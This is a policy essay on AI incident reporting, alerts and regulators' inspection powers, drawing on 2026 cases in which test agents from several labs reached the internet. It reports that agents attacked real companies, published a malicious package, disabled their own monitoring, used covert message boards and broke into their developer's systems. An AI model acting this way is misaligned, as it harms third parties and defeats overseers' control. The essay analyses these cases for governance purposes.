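Makers of medical devices in the United States must report malfunctions as well as injuries to the FDA. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports linked to 823 AI devices the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of devices. Either hundreds of AI devices worked for years with hardly a problem, or the problems did not reach the FDA's database.

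Babic and colleagues conclude that the system is inadequate for assessing AI medical devices. It collects reports of malfunctions, which suits a pump that stops or a screen that goes blank. An AI device can meet its specification and still do harm, because a specification of 95% accuracy allows for errors in the other 5% of cases. Accuracy can also fall when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, or when the relationship between a test result and a disease changes over time. A doctor who sees one wrong result cannot tell whether either problem caused it, and may reasonably assume it is one of the expected errors.

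*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

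Recalls do reach software that gives wrong answers, which is better evidence for the recall system than the thin record of incident reports. But medical AI is a favourable case, because each device has an identified maker and a limited purpose, and its software usually changes only when the maker issues a new version. The 182 recalls also include faults in the surrounding hardware and ordinary software, and an average of three per device suggests that some makers had to try more than once. Neither study measured whether the wrong results stopped after the recall, and the Waymo case suggests that researchers should examine this next.

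### Did OpenAI's disclosure make others search?

The best evidence that alerts can work for AI comes from the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and it appears to have led Meta and Google to do the same.

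Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and in response to it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

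Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single scenario, in which a made-up target company had the same name as a real website. These cases were too rare to find by running a few more tests. Anthropic found them because it had kept the transcripts and because OpenAI had given it something specific to look for, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been isolated.

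All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. Two days later, OpenAI, whose disclosure had started this sequence of events, learned from Irregular of a second incident of its own. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in August.

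TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) reports that Google also heard from Irregular in late July. Meta blamed the same supplier. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

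| Developer | How it learned of its incident | When it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it, by Irregular's account | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular told it | Late July | 18 September |

Only one of the four discoveries is known to have come from a developer's own search in response to the disclosure. The other three probably followed indirectly, since Irregular contacted its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic. Irregular has not said that Anthropic's message prompted its review, but the timing is consistent with that. Google and Meta may also have searched their own records without announcing it, since a developer that found nothing would have had little reason to say so.

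The problem that spread so quickly was more like a defective component than a behavioural hazard. When a supplier discovers that it has shipped bad airbags, it tells every carmaker that bought them. Similarly, Irregular had given its test machines internet access by mistake, and it could tell each customer which tests were affected, close the connection and check that it was closed. Constantin likewise distinguishes between four laboratories losing control of their models and one supplier misconfiguring an environment.

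Closing the connection did not fix the models' behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Google says Gemini did the same. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September, it judged the models more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that they had acted recklessly.

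An incident in Britain shows how people who need a warning may not realise that it applies to them. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI began the evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would, and had switched off filters against misuse. OpenAI's warning described an escape from a sealed environment, so a tester who had chosen to allow internet access may not have thought that it applied. UK AISI discovered the activity on 28 July because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. A more useful warning would have described the general risk that models in hacking exercises will attack real systems if they can reach them.

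Warnings can also help potential victims find out whether they have been affected. After outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. It found edits by the agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy automated traffic, according to an incident log kept by the software developer Willison (2026). The edits had apparently begun on 12 May, almost five months before the foundation learned of them. It would probably have recognised them much earlier if someone had told it what to look for.

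None of these warnings went through an official alert system. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly urged other developers to review their tests, but Google, which already knew about its own incidents, did not think they required public disclosure. Google argued that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. That is a poor reason not to tell other developers and testers, who can learn as much from harmless incidents as from harmful ones, though it may be a fair reason not to alarm the public. An official rapid alert could have reached every developer and testing company in July without naming Google or the victims.

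### Which behavioural hazards an alert can deal with

Alerts work best when the hazard comes from something outside the model that a recipient can recognise, such as a misconfigured test environment, a malicious package or a document with hidden commands. Anthropic's report to the registry that had carried Claude's package included technical indicators that could help staff trace the incident. The registry's security system had removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Alerts also work well for a trick that defeats the safeguards of many models, because each provider can find out within minutes whether it works on its own model.

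An alert can also work for behaviour that appears often enough to measure. GPT-4o's flattery would have suited one, since any provider could have asked its own model a few hundred questions and counted the flattering answers. The alert would need to include the test questions and the results for each model tested. Providers of other models could then check for the same problem themselves rather than trust another authority's finding, and everyone could repeat the same test after a fix.

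An alert about a rare failure that depends on context is useful as a request to search existing records. Recipients cannot confirm the hazard with a few trials, but a provider can search its logs for conversations about bromide, and an ambulance service can replay calls that mention jaw pain. The alert should describe as precisely as possible the situation that triggers the failure and recommend a restriction that works immediately, such as having a dispatcher review every call that mentions jaw pain. A claim that a new version has solved the problem deserves little confidence until weeks of live use support it.

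Alerts have the least effect on faults in published weights, because no one can make the people who hold copies install a correction. The authority can still warn companies that host the model or build products on it, and those companies can add filters or stop offering it. Someone who runs a private copy and wants the dangerous behaviour will ignore the alert, so the only reliable time to act on that hazard is before the developer publishes the weights.

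## What regulators can inspect after a report

An incident report gives the authority the company's own account of what happened. To check that account, the authority needs the legal power to demand evidence, technical access to the system or its records, and staff who can interpret what they obtain. Few public bodies have all three. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. National authorities in the EU, by contrast, may well have strong powers but few staff who have ever tested a model.

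### National authorities and high-risk systems

Article 74 of the AI Act, whose amended text Osborne Clarke reproduces, lets a market surveillance authority demand full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, but only as far as its task requires. The EU's general market surveillance law also lets authorities make unannounced visits and obtain samples under a false identity, and the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. For a hosted product, that could mean opening an account as an ordinary customer, so that the provider cannot give the inspector a version that behaves better than the one customers use.

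The authority can get source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions matter less for behavioural hazards than they seem to, because a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which Article 74 does not mention.

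In the case of the ambulance service whose software ranked a caller with jaw pain too low, the authority could find the provider's expected error rate in the documentation. It might also find that the training data contained very few heart patients with jaw pain. It could use test calls to check whether the current version still makes the mistake. To learn what the software did on that Sunday evening, the authority needs the logs. Article 21 requires providers to hand over logs they control in response to a reasoned request.

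If the product runs on another company's general-purpose model, the product's provider may not have the information the authority needs. The authority can then ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. But the authority has only seven days to take measures, so it may have to act before it knows whether the fault lies in the model or in the product built on it.

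A provider that gives an authority false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching the main duties for high-risk systems can reach 3% of turnover, so a provider might still gain by lying to hide a serious breach. Authorities will have few occasions to use these powers until the high-risk duties apply.

### What the AI Office can demand

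The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. Under Article 91 the Commission, acting through the Office, can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92 the Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can get access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers can face the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident.

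These articles do not expressly let the Office search a developer's premises or order it to keep its records. The Office does have those powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, because the Omnibus added them in July. For those systems it can:

- inspect offices, with a court's permission where national law requires it
- order the company to give access to the system and explain it
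- order the company to retain data and documents
- bring in outside auditors
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists.

The Office could order OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations about bromide, but it has no equally clear power to make a developer preserve the transcripts of a research model that attacked someone during a test. It would make more sense for the power to be clearer for test runs, because conversations with the public contain far more private information.

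A developer could also refuse to cooperate on the ground that the Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply when a test unintentionally reaches the open internet. This argument is not strong, because the drafters probably meant planned trials.

### California's office collects reports

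The Office of Emergency Services runs California's reporting mechanism, according to the California Assembly's analysis. SB 53 gives the office no power to test a model, examine logs or visit a laboratory. If an official doubts a report and asks for more information, the developer can decline.

The state's main investigative tool is a lawsuit, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack will probably give the state far more evidence than SB 53's short form would have. But litigation is slow, and a company being sued has a strong reason not to volunteer information.

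*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. The narrower scope leaves out Irregular, the company whose misconfigured tests let several developers' models reach the internet. Irregular held some of the most useful records of those incidents, but neither state's law requires it to tell anyone about them.

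### Who would do the inspecting

Only nine of the 27 EU member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026, according to *EU's AI Act 'Teeth Pulled' by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations* (Callahan, 2026). The deadline was August 2025, and even a designated authority may have no engineers. The count is only a rough guide, because the article, from a trade news site, gives no source for it and the Commission does not appear to publish an official one. It does fit the slow progress that helped delay the high-risk rules.

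The Commission does not appear to publish how many of the AI Office's staff can evaluate a model either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, gives an idea of how much work one incident takes. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Someone reading eight hours a day would need roughly five weeks to read a transcript of four million tokens, or about three million words, and more than a century to read 1,300 of that length.

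The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They found these agents unreliable and often couldn't check their work. The investigators were also using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but says it might have missed a lie.

A small country's authority could not easily pay for such an investigation. The AI Act provides for shared EU testing facilities that can advise national authorities, and the AI Office can recover its costs from a company that it finds in breach of the rules for AI systems. These provisions do not help at the start of an inquiry if nobody at the authority knows which records to request.

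### Which evidence can contradict a company

| Evidence | What an inspector learns | A claim it could disprove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company knew, planned and promised, and when | "We did not know", if a dated message shows that staff did | The company wrote them and usually selects them |
| Querying the model | How the current version behaves | "We have fixed it", if the failure recurs | A good answer proves little when failures are rare, and the old version may be gone |
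| Logs | What the model did in a particular case | "It happened only once" | They may be incomplete, or an agent may have altered them |
| Internal access | Which records exist and how the company chose the ones it shared | "We have given you everything" | It takes skilled people and, without legal power, an invitation |

Documents are the easiest evidence to demand, and they can be enough to show that a company's argument is weak. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But regulators can use documents to contradict a company only if someone there wrote down the inconvenient fact, while logs can reveal things that nobody at the company has noticed.

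### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation is the fullest public record of what voluntary access can achieve. The transcripts suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to generate the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. This matters for designing safeguards, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive.

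The investigators' findings depended heavily on which transcripts they saw. OpenAI first gave them about 285, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. Before they saw this larger set on their third visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was the name of the agents that had founded the message board and organised much of the work. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming, and nothing suggests that it chose the first set to mislead, but an inspector who saw only that set would have misunderstood who was coordinating the agents.

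OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out:

- the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would.

A regulator deciding whether to let testing resume would need the last two answers most. METR also did not check OpenAI's published report on the incident and had not seen it before publication.

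METR could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had the right to redact anything not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how the model was trained and used.

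Some evidence was lost on 6 July, two days before the main message board appeared, when OpenAI replaced the software repository that agents had been misusing and so erased the messages on an earlier board. The replacement was a reasonable security measure, but because of it METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. By 19 July agents had gained control of the system that stored the main board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages before then but cannot rule it out.

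METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much an outsider's view can depend on unpublished material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently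 ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Someone who read only the public report would still have had more confidence in the monitoring than the full evidence supported, even if every sentence in the report was true. California has a similar problem with the risk summaries that large developers send it, because it has no clear right to see the examples behind them.

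For the other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Because the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them does not show how much difference the extra data made. In both cases METR accepted the company's main conclusion but found a problem in the safeguards or thresholds behind it, so an official inspector should probably examine those too.

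Preparing for an outside inspection can also uncover incidents that a developer missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's July search for break-ins by Claude, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incident as serious.

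### Developers control what inspectors hear about

An authority usually opens an inquiry because a developer noticed something and decided to report it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and traced many of the criteria's weaknesses to data. A reporting trigger cannot work if it depends on facts nobody has. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or see a thief copy its weights, but any resulting harm happens elsewhere, and the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved.

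Gomez and colleagues would require a report before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no one can see both the risk and its consequences. Countries must similarly notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Under the proposed rule, developers could no longer cite a lack of confirmed harm as a reason not to report, but they would still decide how hard to look for problems.

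Continuous harms are even harder to inspect, because there is no event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which Gomez and colleagues put at around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic has reported that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to disempower the user. The two companies measured different things, so a regulator cannot compare their figures. Gomez and colleagues propose agreed categories of harm, with a report due when a rate changes abnormally, much as banks track fraud losses against a set tolerance. An inspector could then check a company's count by applying the same definition to a sample of conversations.

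EU law gives the authorities other ways to learn of a problem. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk. None of them can normally see what happens in a developer's tests.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

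The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which became public in October, are the first real test of its powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations as early as December. That plan was reported by Bloomberg, and the Commission has not announced any investigations.

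The Office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance only if the information it requested was insufficient, so a vague reply could allow it to test the model directly. OpenAI encrypted the model behind the Hugging Face attack but has not reported deleting it. Lawyers dispute whether the Office's powers cover unreleased models. If they do, the Office could ask to examine the model that METR was unable to query.

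The Commission could also ask about anything METR's inquiry left out, starting with what staff knew in May. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about its model's entry into the Australian Medicare portal. A formal investigation could quickly establish whether it did. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

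### Embedded assessors, preserved data and an investigation board

Developers have begun to give some outside evaluators ongoing access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

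Embedded assessors already know where the records are when something goes wrong, whereas METR's investigators at OpenAI needed three visits to get a nearly complete set. But assessors lack the legal authority of bank examiners, who work for the government. An AI company can end its arrangement with an assessor, and the authorities learn only what the assessor publishes. These agreements would be much more useful if they let assessors speak to the regulator in confidence, without the company's redactions.

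GovAI recommends specifying in law the data that frontier developers must preserve. This is the cheapest of the proposed remedies and should come first, because investigators cannot recover an erased message board. Current EU rules mostly protect evidence only after a report or an order from the AI Office. A better rule would require developers to preserve the transcripts, the system logs and a copy of the model as soon as staff suspect that an agent has broken its limits. Privacy is a weak objection, since most test runs involve no customers.

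GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law does not require. The transport-style investigation board that Dixon and Frase proposed for CSET in 2024 could carry them out. METR has also called for root cause investigations, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A board with a right of access could assess whether a fix will work, which OpenAI excluded from METR's scope. The board would need enough serious incidents to justify a permanent technical staff, but that no longer seems hard to meet after 2026.

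Companies object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. This concern is legitimate because details of how a laboratory trains its models are very valuable to competitors. It justifies leaving those details out of published reports, but not withholding them from officials, because Article 78 of the AI Act already requires officials to keep such information confidential.

Security is a stronger objection. Transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks, and an authority that stored them alongside copies of model weights would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors can avoid storing the material by examining it on the company's premises or through a secure remote connection. But they then depend on the company's computers, and perhaps on its models, as METR did, and the company could in principle see everything they searched for. Inspectors should at least bring a different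 developer's model to read the material.

The risk that inspectors grow too close to the company is the hardest to remove, because few people can do this work, and most of them have worked for a frontier developer, hope to work for one, or need one's cooperation. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free computing credits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, the proposed US FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditor to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the developers it checks. That report would be more useful if it also counted how often each auditor had publicly disagreed with the company it was assessing.

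## What makes companies report or stay silent

A company that reports an incident it discovered in its own records may face lawsuits, lose customers and give legislators a reason to tighten the rules. A company that stays silent risks a fine if the incident comes out later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident will cost a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business once it becomes public. A company that reports the incident is certain to pay this, while one that stays silent pays it, plus a fine, only if somebody finds out. With a fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 99%. With a fine of $300 million, reporting is cheaper if that chance is above 25%. Legislators can also lower the cost of reporting. If legal protection halved it, reporting would be cheaper above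 a chance of about 50%, even with the $1 million fine.

The calculation simplifies real decisions, since a failed cover-up usually adds to the damage and some managers report because they think it is right. But it shows why the threat of a fine does little to make a company report an incident that only the company can see, as is the case with many incidents in testing.

In the United States, a candid developer mostly has to fear lawsuits under consumer-protection and nuisance law, which state lawyers have turned to instead of hacking law. As Fischer and Presta explain, the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that would be when an agent acts by itself. Under consumer-protection law, a company's past statements about its safety can matter as much as what its agents did.

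### Why pilots report and most railways did not

A reporting system used for both learning and punishment tends to fail at one of them, because people stop reporting their own mistakes when they can be fined for them. The US chose learning for its aviation system after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

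The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. A pilot who files within 10 days of an inadvertent mistake can avoid a fine or suspension if they had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the mistake as a violation, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

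Wei and Heim attribute the success of the Aviation Safety Reporting System to its protection from punishment and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They also note that it has revealed hazards that no other source had found. People have filed more than two million reports, which shows that they trust the system, but this count doesn't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

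The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design, again with NASA as the recipient. By 2022 only 23 of about 800 US railways had joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The share of railway workers covered was higher than the share of railways, because Amtrak took part and is much larger than a small local line. After a freight train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the largest freight railways promised to join, but talks stalled over whether they could still discipline workers who used the system.

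Any pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, but a railway worker can use the railway system modelled on NASA's only if the employer has signed up. A voluntary system for AI that depended on each developer's consent could easily end up like the railways', with the companies that most need it staying out.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI developers, which compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A regulator might come to serve AI companies' interests if it worked as closely with them as the FAA does with airlines.

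Immunity in aviation incident reporting protects individuals who made an honest mistake, but not their airlines. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence for protecting an engineer who reports a runaway agent, and much weaker evidence for protecting the company that ran it. Removing names from reports also protects anonymity less well in AI, because so few companies train frontier models.

### What breach notification laws achieved

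The best numbers on mandatory reporting come from data breaches. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had leaked. The laws differ in whom else the organisation must tell and which breaches count, so researchers can compare states.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses identity-theft reports collected by the Federal Trade Commission over about 20 years. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not, with the weights chosen so that the average closely matches the state's identity-theft rate before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after the law changes.

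| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Organisation must notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| It must also notify the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.58% |
| It must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| It must notify people within a fixed time | −9.32% |
| Encrypted data counts if the thief also took the key | −11.46% |
| Victims can sue | −3.40% |
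| It must disclose even breaches that it considers low-risk | +4.91% |

Wei and Heim cite slightly higher figures from Kesari's work, 10.1% for notifying attorneys general and 13.1% for the encryption rule. In both versions, the outcome is the number of people who reported identity theft, not the number of breaches.

The estimates are uncertain because many victims never report identity theft and the artificial twins matched some states poorly, particularly for the time limit. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) compared states before and after their laws took effect and found no drop in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. A notification law can reveal hidden breaches, which might mask a real fall in their number, but that would not explain why misuse did not fall. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff,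 which Kesari discusses, agrees that notifying regulators is associated with less identity theft but found the opposite for encryption rules and time limits. The finding about regulators is therefore the better supported of Kesari's two main results, though it is still disputed.

How far Kesari's finding applies to AI depends on what caused the effect, which the study's method cannot determine. Attorneys general may be better than companies at warning consumers, who can then freeze their credit. That would tell us little about AI, because a person who has followed a chatbot's bad advice has no comparable way to limit the harm. If organisations improved their security because they feared an investigation, the effect should carry over, since AI developers fear investigations too. Nobody will be able to repeat the study for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and they sell the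 same models in every state.

The encryption result is most useful here as a lesson about drafting. Legislators had exempted encrypted data because a thief cannot read it. Some organisations apparently used the exemption even when the thief had taken the key, until states closed the loophole. The wording of SB 53 similarly lets developers avoid reporting an agent's deception by deciding that it did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk.

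In the last row of the table, requiring organisations to disclose low-risk breaches was associated with more identity theft. Kesari suggests that exempting these breaches helped because organisations usually had to investigate a breach before claiming the exemption, and may have improved their security in the process. The disclosures also went to consumers, who may ignore repeated warnings. Confidential near-miss reports to a regulator would avoid that problem and could require the same investigation, so the finding does not necessarily count against them.

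### How Cruise left out the worst part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, within a day. Its first report and the follow-up ten days later described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise staff also met several authorities on 3 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to play a video of the crash without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although more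 than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the car's first stop. The department learned of the rest from another government agency, asked for the complete recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentations.

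The fines came much later:

- In June 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report in more detail for at least two years.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors ended its robotaxi funding in December 2024.

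Cruise could have given a fairly sympathetic account on the first day, because another driver had caused the accident and fled. Full disclosure might not have saved its permits, since a car that drags someone is dangerous even if the company reports it honestly. But omitting the dragging gave the authorities reason to question everything else Cruise had told them, as well as the software fault.

The Cruise case had two conditions that are missing for most frontier AI. Cruise needed a permit to operate, so California could stop it within weeks without going to court, but US AI developers need no such permit to train or test a model. Cruise also had a clear duty to report the crash, so leaving something out was an offence. But a developer that decides an incident falls below SB 53's threshold files nothing and therefore makes no false statement. When the threshold is vague, a cautious lawyer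 may prefer filing no report to filing an incomplete one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI soon faced questions from many authorities after it disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. In September the company disclosed six more cases of troubling behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. California opened an investigation the same month and sued on 16 November.

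California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state is suing under its laws against unfair and deceptive business practices and public nuisances, not under SB 53. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

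California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's own disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October account of agents that had disabled their own monitoring, and a later research paper showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the state used those reports as evidence.

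But OpenAI may have been sued partly for what it held back, not only for what it disclosed. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

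The fines would again probably worry OpenAI less than an order that let a judge supervise how it tests its models. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer misled by a safety claim.

Other developers could conclude from the suit that they should disclose everything early, or that they should write down as little as possible. The second conclusion is more dangerous, because it would leave investigators without the records they need. California could discourage it by stating publicly how much credit a company gets for a prompt and complete report.

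### Penalties or immunity

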